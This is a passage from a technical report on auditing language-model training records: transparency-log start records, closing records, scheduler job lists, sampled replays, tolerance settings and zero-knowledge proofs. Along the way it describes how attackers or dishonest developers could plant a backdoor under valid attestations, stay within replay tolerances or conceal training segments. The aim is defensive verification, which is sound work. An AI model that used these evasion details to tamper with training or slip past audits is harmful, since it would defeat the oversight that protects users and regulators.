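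Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to detect stages that someone has left out of a model's development, and they list producers who conceal dependencies as one of the threats. A verifier can notice that a stage is missing if the policy requires that stage. But no policy can name an abandoned branch in advance, so a verifier needs a separate list of what was started to find a branch that the developer left out.

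### Numbering segments and logging their starts

The simplest list is a sequence of numbers. The launcher numbers each segment in order as the segment starts, before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the record of segment 7 is missing, the numbers jump from 6 to 8. Checking for gaps catches lost files and careless deletions.

A missing record at the end of the sequence leaves no gap in the numbers. If the developer continued past the final checkpoint in a 38th segment, disliked the result and deleted the record, the remaining numbers would still run from 1 to 37. A developer who holds the launcher's key could also remove segment 7 and renumber the rest. At about 9 milliseconds per signature, re-signing the 30 later records would take less than a second.

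To prevent this, someone outside the developer's control needs to hold evidence recorded before the outcome was known. The launcher can sign a start record containing the run's name, the segment number, the job identifier and the digests of the parent checkpoint and configuration. It then submits this record to a transparency log, an append-only list that outsiders can audit, and waits for confirmation before starting the job. If the developer later drops segment 7, the segment's start record stays in the log.

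Other proposals also register training in advance. In *SciCheck*, a scientist posts each candidate configuration to a tamper-evident ledger before training, and the ledger keeps every attempt and its verdict, including rejected ones. But the scientist can first try any number of configurations without recording them. A log of start records would have the same limit, because it wouldn't include trial runs that the developer never registers. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests committing the hashes of training datasets to such a log before training, so nobody can change the claimed data afterwards. For mid-training, the developer could commit the data manifests for all four stages before segment 1.

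Sigstore runs a public log called Rekor. Some changes that Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced affect its use for start records:

- The log no longer returns signed timestamps, so the launcher has to get one from a separate timestamp authority and keep it.
- The log no longer has a search index, so a verifier can't simply ask for all of a run's start records.
- The log doesn't store attestations, so the developer has to keep the start records themselves.
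- Sigstore periodically opens a new log and freezes the old one, so a long run may have entries in two logs.

The loss of the search index mainly makes it harder to check that the record is complete. The log returns a proof of inclusion for each record it accepts, but a developer can present 35 of these proofs and leave out the other two. To catch this, the verifier has to watch the log for the launcher's identity during the run or read through the entries afterwards. Sigstore offers a monitoring tool, but its documentation describes monitoring by identity as a work in progress that supports a limited set of identities and entry types.

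Waiting for the log could also delay training. A normal response takes a few seconds, which hardly matters when a large job restarts, but Sigstore's availability target is 99.5%, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. During an outage, a launcher could start the job once it has a signed timestamp and submit the start record when the log is back. The verifier should accept the late entry if the timestamp came before the job began.

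The start record's timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time, but training could have begun earlier. The verifier can compare this timestamp with those of later checkpoints to look for impossible timings. If the 250 steps to the next checkpoint normally take 40 minutes, a developer who signs that checkpoint five minutes after the start record has to explain how they finished it so soon.

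### The closing record and the job list

The developer signs the closing record when the run ends. It might look like this, with two of the 37 entries shown:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "stage4-step-6000", "digest": {"sha256": "d3c7..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:training-closing:v0",
  "predicate": {
    "run": "375b-mid-training",
    "segmentsStarted": 37,
    "segments": [
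      {"number": 7,
       "startRecord": {"sha256": "52ab..."},
       "endRecord": {"sha256": "e90c..."}},
      {"number": 8,
       "startRecord": {"sha256": "b716..."},
       "endRecord": {"sha256": "04fd..."}}
    ]
  }
}
```

The `endRecord` field holds the hash of the full segment record or the stub. If the launcher failed and left neither, the field should be empty and the developer should explain why.

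A closing record fixes the end of the sequence, so the developer can't quietly remove the last few segments later or show different sets of records to different verifiers. The developer can still leave a segment off the list, but that would mean signing a false statement, which the log or the cluster's job list could expose.

The job list comes from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. According to *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team's cluster uses the Slurm scheduler, shares its machines with other work and runs training under dedicated accounts. It is safer for the verifier to ask for every job above a certain size during the run, not just those under the dedicated accounts, because a hidden training job might have used a different account. The list should include each job's start time, end time and number of machines.

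Jobs and segments may not match one to one, because a single job could relaunch the training program several times and another could fail before loading a checkpoint. The start record should therefore include the scheduler's job number. Public training logs are a poor substitute for the job list because one log can cover many segments. The K2 Team publishes the 375B model's logs as eight runs, although mid-training alone had about 37 segments.

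The verifier can combine the lists. If N is the set of segments in the closing record, L the set with start records in the log, J the set in the scheduler's job list and R the set with records that the developer has supplied, the missing records are

M = (N ∪ L ∪ J) \ R.

M should be empty. A segment that appears in L or J but not in N is also a warning sign, even if its record is available, because the developer left it out of a list that was supposed to be complete.

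| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive numbers | Lost or deleted records in the middle of the run | Missing records at the end, and renumbering | The developer, who controls the launcher |
| Start records in a log | Registered segments that the developer later dropped | Segments that the developer never registered | The log's operator and the timestamp authority |
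| Closing record | Missing records at the end, and later changes to the list | Segments left off the list | The developer |
| Scheduler's job list | Training jobs with no record | Jobs on other clusters, and entries deleted from the list | The cluster's operator |

Outsiders can rely less on the log's operator by checking that the log only grows. Sigstore also plans to have independent witnesses confirm the log's state, which would make it harder to show different versions of the log to different people.

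A job list offers little protection against a dishonest developer who also runs the cluster, although it can still catch mistakes. It is much stronger evidence if the developer rents the machines and the cloud provider supplies the list. An outside audit works best with start records in a monitored log, a closing record, and a job list from an independent operator. If the developer owns the cluster, the audit depends mainly on the log.

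### Common faults

The table shows how some common faults appear to a verifier.

| Fault | How it shows | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only hashing | The checkpoint manifest lists no optimizer files, although the segment is supposed to have loaded the full state | Reject the claim of an exact continuation, and ask for a digest of the full state |
| Reused step number | Two checkpoints have the same stage and step but different digests | Follow the digest, and reject the join if the record gives only a step number |
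| Backdated record | The stated start time is well before the trusted timestamp, or earlier than the parent checkpoint | Reject the stated time, and accept the record only if the developer can explain the difference |
| Missing stub | A segment is in the closing record, log or job list but has neither a stub nor a full record | Withhold acceptance until the developer supplies one |
| Data gap | The first text isn't the one that follows the parent's position | Look for a change entry, and reject the join if there is none |

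Every rollback in this example reuses at least one step number, so a reused number isn't suspicious in itself. But if a record identifies the parent only as "step 10,250", nobody can tell whether the parent is the version from segment 6 or segment 8.

Backdating is easier when one key signs the whole run. Liu and Sharma's system uses each key for only one record, then derives the next key through a one-way function. Someone who steals the current key can't compute the earlier ones from it, so they can't forge older records. A developer who secretly kept the old keys could still backdate records, so the verifier also needs timestamps from someone other than the developer.

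Some faults call for rejection, but others may be clerical errors. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes allowing an artifact, blocking it, or quarantining it if the evidence is insufficient, with a list of the missing claims and what the developer has to do about them. The proposal has no test results yet, but the approach suits training records well. A loop or an invalid signature should lead to rejection, while a missing stub for a 40-step attempt should lead to quarantine, as long as the verifier doesn't treat quarantine as acceptance.

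### Limits of a valid record

If a record passes every check, the verifier knows that permitted signers have described a connected history leading to this model, and that the available lists show no missing segments. The checks don't prove that the machines carried out the training described.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* describes an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a hidden backdoor and a valid chain of attestations. Because training is not deterministic, retraining the model on clean machines would give different weights anyway, so a mismatch wouldn't reveal the attack. The paper concludes that SLSA and in-toto only move the problem, because the verifier now has to trust whoever produces the attestations and the environment they describe.

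In the constructed record, an attacker might control the machines during segment 14 and alter the weights just before the job saves the checkpoint at step 23,250. The launcher would hash the altered files and sign the result. Segment 15 would load them, confirm that the digest matched, and continue. The other 22 segments would follow in the same way, and the whole record would pass. Keeping the signing key away from the training job wouldn't help, because the launcher would still sign an accurate digest of the altered checkpoint.

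Similar attacks on ordinary software have already happened. According to the same study, attackers in early 2026 used a compromised dependency in the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a software library, to publish a version that stole passwords and keys. A compromised pipeline can produce valid signatures because the legitimate system did build the malicious file.

A dishonest developer is even harder to guard against, and SLSA offers no solution if the source code is closed. The developer could register every start on time, fill in a plausible record for each segment and sign a matching closing record. They could also train the model between segments without recording it, then present the result as the output of a recorded segment.

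Even if the record is accepted, the training data may be inaccurate, unlawfully obtained or contain poisoned examples, because a matching digest shows only that a segment's record names the permitted dataset.

A verifier can narrow the gap by recomputing the steps that give exactly the same result each time. The study recommends separating these deterministic steps, which anyone can repeat and compare by digest, from the training itself. In this example, a verifier with the necessary files could repeat the averaging at the start and the conversion for release. All 37 training segments would remain unchecked, and testing them requires evidence from outside the records.

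## Re-running a segment to test its record

A verifier can replay a segment to test whether the training happened as recorded. The verifier loads the parent checkpoint, repeats the stated steps on the stated data, and compares the result with the child checkpoint in the record. Without a replay, matching digests show only that the records are consistent with each other.

The verifier can re-run just part of a segment, because any two checkpoints in the segment can serve as parent and child. The natural unit is an interval, the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints. In K2-Horizon's training, an interval is about 250 steps.

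### The cost of one replay

For the 375B model, 250 steps cover 250 × 33,554,432 ≈ 8.4 × 10⁹ tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, the replay takes

C ≈ 6 × (2.36 × 10¹⁰) × (8.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

The segment is 0.056% of the 450,000 pre-training steps. 64 GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would re-run it in about 13 hours.

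Memory sets a minimum size for the verifier's cluster. The full training state is about 4.5 terabytes, and *K2-Horizon* reports that each of the K2 Team's machines has eight 141-gigabyte GPUs. The verifier would need five such machines to hold the state in GPU memory, before counting any working space.

### How many intervals to replay

Pre-training had about 1,800 intervals on the accepted trajectory. If exactly one is false and the verifier replays k of them, chosen at random, the chance of catching it is k/1,800. The verifier therefore has to repeat 10% of pre-training for a 10% chance. If a share s of the intervals is false, the chance of catching at least one is much better:

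P ≥ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

| Intervals replayed | Operations | One false interval | 1% false | 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.6% | 10% | 65% |
| 29 | 3.4 × 10²² | 1.6% | 25% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 299 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 17% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,710 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer who skipped much of the training but poor at catching a single act of tampering. In the constructed record of mid-training, an attacker altered the weights just before the job saved one checkpoint. Only the interval ending at that checkpoint would fail a replay, because the training after it started from the altered weights and ran as recorded.

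*SciCheck* tested this kind of sampling on networks with up to 500,000 weights. The cheating runs skipped part of the training and filled the gap with copied statistics plus a little noise. None of the statistical detectors could distinguish these runs from honest ones, so a plausible training log is weak evidence that the training took place. Replaying ten random stretches of 50 steps caught every run that had skipped half its training and at least 96% of those that had skipped 30%, but it missed between 31% and 49% of those that had skipped 10%, depending on the type of network.

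The developer must not know in advance which intervals the verifier will choose. *SciCheck* picks them using a random value generated only after the developer has committed to the checkpoints. If the verifier plans a fixed number of tests and announces them during the run, the developer can cheat freely after the last one. Choosing each interval independently with a small fixed probability avoids this, because the developer can't use past choices to predict future ones.

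### Why an honest replay can differ

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Training involves enormous numbers of such sums, and GPUs split them into parts that they calculate in parallel. A verifier with 64 GPUs has to divide each batch differently from a larger cluster, which changes the order of the sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe several other causes:

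- Some chips multiply and add in one operation with one rounding, while others round twice.
- Some treat extremely small numbers as zero.
- The same random seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware.
- Many data loaders change the order of the data when the number of workers changes.

They also distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic job gives identical results each time on the same machine with the same software, while a reproducible one also gives identical results on different hardware, which most outside verifiers need.

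Repeated attempts to train the 375B model from step 199,500 also ended differently, and one avoided the spike that stopped most of the others. *K2-Horizon* gives no cause, so the episode doesn't show how much rounding alone can change a run. Even so, a verifier who replays a stretch like this shouldn't reject the record just because the replay spikes and the recorded run didn't.

### What a tolerance lets through

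If the replay won't match bit for bit, the verifier has to decide how close is close enough. *SciCheck* measures the error as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where w stands for the parent's weights, w′ for the recorded child's and ŵ for the replayed child's. The error is the distance between the two versions of the child, divided by the distance that the replay moved from the parent. A perfect match gives 0. If the developer did no training and saved the parent again as the child, the error is 1.

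The verifier sets the tolerance by replaying parts of an honest run and adding a margin. For *SciCheck*'s image classifier, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a checkpoint could pass even if it were off by most of the distance training had moved the weights. In one test, the developer computed only 35 of the 50 steps in a stretch, and the error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

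Checking training by replay dates from 2021, when the proof-of-learning scheme was introduced. Developers logged their checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier re-ran parts of the logged training, accepting small differences. According to *SciCheck*, other researchers later found ways to construct logs that pass this check with less work than honest training takes.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the tolerance can grow with the length of the replay. In its tests, a dishonest training provider added a small push towards chosen wrong answers to each update, with the push as strong as the check allowed. The check followed proof-of-learning in comparing weights by distance. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, no attacks succeeded when the verifier replayed one step at a time, but 19% succeeded at 200 steps and all of them did at 2,000.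 For an image classifier, 60% of attacks succeeded even at one step.

Su and colleagues' own method compares gradients instead of weights. The verifier replays the interval, then calculates the gradient at both the replayed and the recorded weights on the same batch of data. The differences must stay within limits set by honest replays on ten types of GPU. None of the same attacks succeeded against this check, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. When a committee of five replayed 5% of the intervals at that length, total computation rose by 14.3%.

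This is the most promising approach for a developer who can't make training exactly reproducible, but the tests covered only fine-tuning, mostly of a single part of each model. The 14.3% figure comes from training about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state. To check a pre-training run, a verifier would need to set new limits for it and compare the optimizer state closely, since the next segment loads that state.

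Proof-of-training-data, another earlier approach, checks for signs that a model has memorised the examples it saw most recently. Su and colleagues tested a version of it against the same attack on Qwen3-4B, and 86% of the attack attempts succeeded, the same as with no check. Donaghy and colleagues argue that both earlier methods could miss a backdoor, because an attacker can plant one with only a few examples.

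### Making replay exact

Donaghy and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by training a model, OPEN-1B, whose steps anyone can reproduce bit for bit. They trained its 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Their software fixes the order of every sum, including those that combine results from different machines, and keeps the data in the same order regardless of how many GPUs are running. An auditor can therefore repeat a step of the 48-GPU run on a single GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer.

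The released checkpoints are 100 steps apart, and every step has a hash. A typical step took 28 seconds on the cluster, so one GPU of the same type would need roughly 20 minutes to repeat it. Repeating the whole run on one GPU would take more than three years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each check a few steps.

Engineering problems divided the run into seven segments. Each new segment started from the latest checkpoint and repeated some of the previous segment's steps. The team checked the restart by comparing the two segments' hashes for those steps. A run as prone to interruptions as K2-Horizon's could get many such checks without training any extra steps if it were exactly reproducible. An outsider would still have to trust that the developer ran the repeated steps both times.

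Exactness slowed OPEN-1B's software to about a fifth of the speed of a standard, optimised PyTorch version on 48 GPUs. Hashing the state at every step added about six seconds per step, making the software 6.7 times slower than the standard version. To limit the slowdown, the team used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the model, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit comparison run.

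A developer who needs exact results only on one type of hardware can get them with less slowdown. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The slowdown is probably larger for the 375B model, whose layers are each split across the eight GPUs in a machine. Those GPUs constantly combine their partial results, and the same paper estimates that existing deterministic settings for this reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

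Even an exact replay can fail to match the record when nobody has tampered with it, because processors occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens roughly once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of ten million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. They list telling these errors apart from deliberate tampering as an open problem, so a single mismatch should be investigated before anyone concludes that tampering occurred.

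### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the developer to show someone the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. The verifier checks a short proof instead of repeating the calculation, but creating the proof usually takes far more computation than the calculation itself.

For large language models, current proofs of the training computation cover only small updates to an existing model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe an earlier system, zkDL, that covers full training, but of convolutional networks (often used for images) with tens of millions of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Its system replaces the GPU's usual arithmetic with a fixed-point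 approximation, so it doesn't prove the exact calculation that an ordinary training job performs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for whole pre-training runs that would prove the GPU's actual arithmetic. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The design then has three kinds of proof:

- A genesis proof links this commitment to real computation. An auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer trains for one step on them from the initial weights and proves that the step followed the stated procedure.
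- Step proofs cover moments that the auditor picks during or after the run. The developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. When challenged, the developer reruns the chosen step and proves that randomly selected numbers in it are correct.
- Ex-ante attestations enforce limits that the developer declared at the start. For example, each step proof can add to a running total of operations and show that the total is still below the declared maximum.

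A separate device hashes the traffic between machines, because a developer could otherwise publish consistent hashes for a calculation that never ran on the cluster.

With 4,605 random entries, a step proof is almost certain to catch a fault that affects at least 1% of a result, but if only 0.01% of the entries are wrong, the chance of catching the fault is about 37%.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that storing the weights for the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. These estimates leave out the cost of the proofs. Each step proof involves about 2.6 × 10¹³ elementary constraints. If 1,024 GPUs can process a billion constraints per second, as the paper assumes, proving one step would take about seven hours.

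The paper forecasts a usable proof of concept in about three years. Its riskiest assumption is that the backward pass, which works out how to change a model's weights, can be proved at a useful scale. According to the paper, nobody has yet done this in native arithmetic for a full language model. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, so it wouldn't cover K2-Horizon's 375B model.

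Rollbacks would also need special treatment, because the proofs form one chain from the initial weights to the final ones, and a rollback would have to continue from an earlier link. Unless the developer carried the running total of operations forward, the total would return to its value at that link and omit the operations in the abandoned branch.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a property of the finished checkpoint, such as its loss on sequences an auditor cares about, to avoid the computation needed to prove training. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the tests covered. Proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but the proof can't show which steps produced the checkpoint. It would therefore complement a checkpoint graph without testing any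 of its segments.

### Replaying before the checkpoints are gone

All of these replay tests need a parent checkpoint, and the K2 Team usually keeps only one every 5,000 steps. The team keeps these for evaluation, which needs only the weights. A developer who wants to allow later replays should also keep the optimizer state and the rest of the training state with each retained checkpoint.

If replay is exact, the verifier doesn't need the child's files. It can start from the retained checkpoint at step 80,000, save the state every 250 steps in the original format, and compare each digest with the record. If replay is only approximate, comparing digests doesn't work, because two almost identical checkpoints have completely different digests. The verifier needs the files at both ends of the segment.

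One option is to replay all 5,000 steps between two retained checkpoints, which takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations, or 1.1% of pre-training. The verifier can do this years later, but the tolerance may have to be very loose over so many steps. Su and colleagues' longest test of any kind was 4,000 steps. Sampling with long replays also takes more compute. Replaying 29 of these gaps would repeat 32% of pre-training, compared with 1.6% for 29 ordinary intervals.

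Testing before deletion is better for most runs. The developer could keep every checkpoint from the latest 5,000 steps, which would take about 91 terabytes, and submit their digests to a public log. A random draw would then select which intervals to test. The developer would keep the checkpoints at both ends of each selected interval until the verifier had finished, and delete the rest on the usual schedule. If each interval had a 1.6% chance of selection, the verifier would replay about one interval every 15,500 steps.

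The main difficulty is that a verifier from outside the company needs access to the weights, the data and a suitable cluster while the model is still secret. If the verifier has to use the developer's own machines, the result again depends partly on trusting the developer.

Abandoned branches need their own samples if the developer plans to keep only checkpoints from the accepted trajectory. A developer might falsely cite a failed branch as the reason for skipping data, or use one to explain cluster time that went into another model. Keeping two neighbouring checkpoints from a branch takes about 9 terabytes and lets a verifier test the interval between them. If the random draw happens soon after each checkpoint is saved, it covers these branches automatically, because nobody yet knows which ones the developer will abandon. The developer should still keep a pair from any branch that led to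 a change in the data or settings.

| Strategy | Steps per test | Share of pre-training per test | Storage with full training state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay between retained checkpoints | 5,000 | 1.1% | About 410 TB for 90 checkpoints | Loose tolerance unless replay is exact |
| Test before deletion | 250 | 0.056% | About 91 TB at a time, plus chosen pairs | Verifier needs access during the run |
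| Keep a sample from abandoned branches | 250 | 0.056% | About 9 TB per pair | Many short attempts saved no checkpoint |

For an attempt that saved no checkpoint, the verifier can only compare the replay's losses with those in the training log. Repeating the attempt that ran from step 199,500 to step 199,543 would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a sixth of what an ordinary interval takes. A replay with the same spike would support the developer's account, but the verifier could conclude very little from a replay without it, since one of the K2 Team's attempts from that checkpoint also had no spike.
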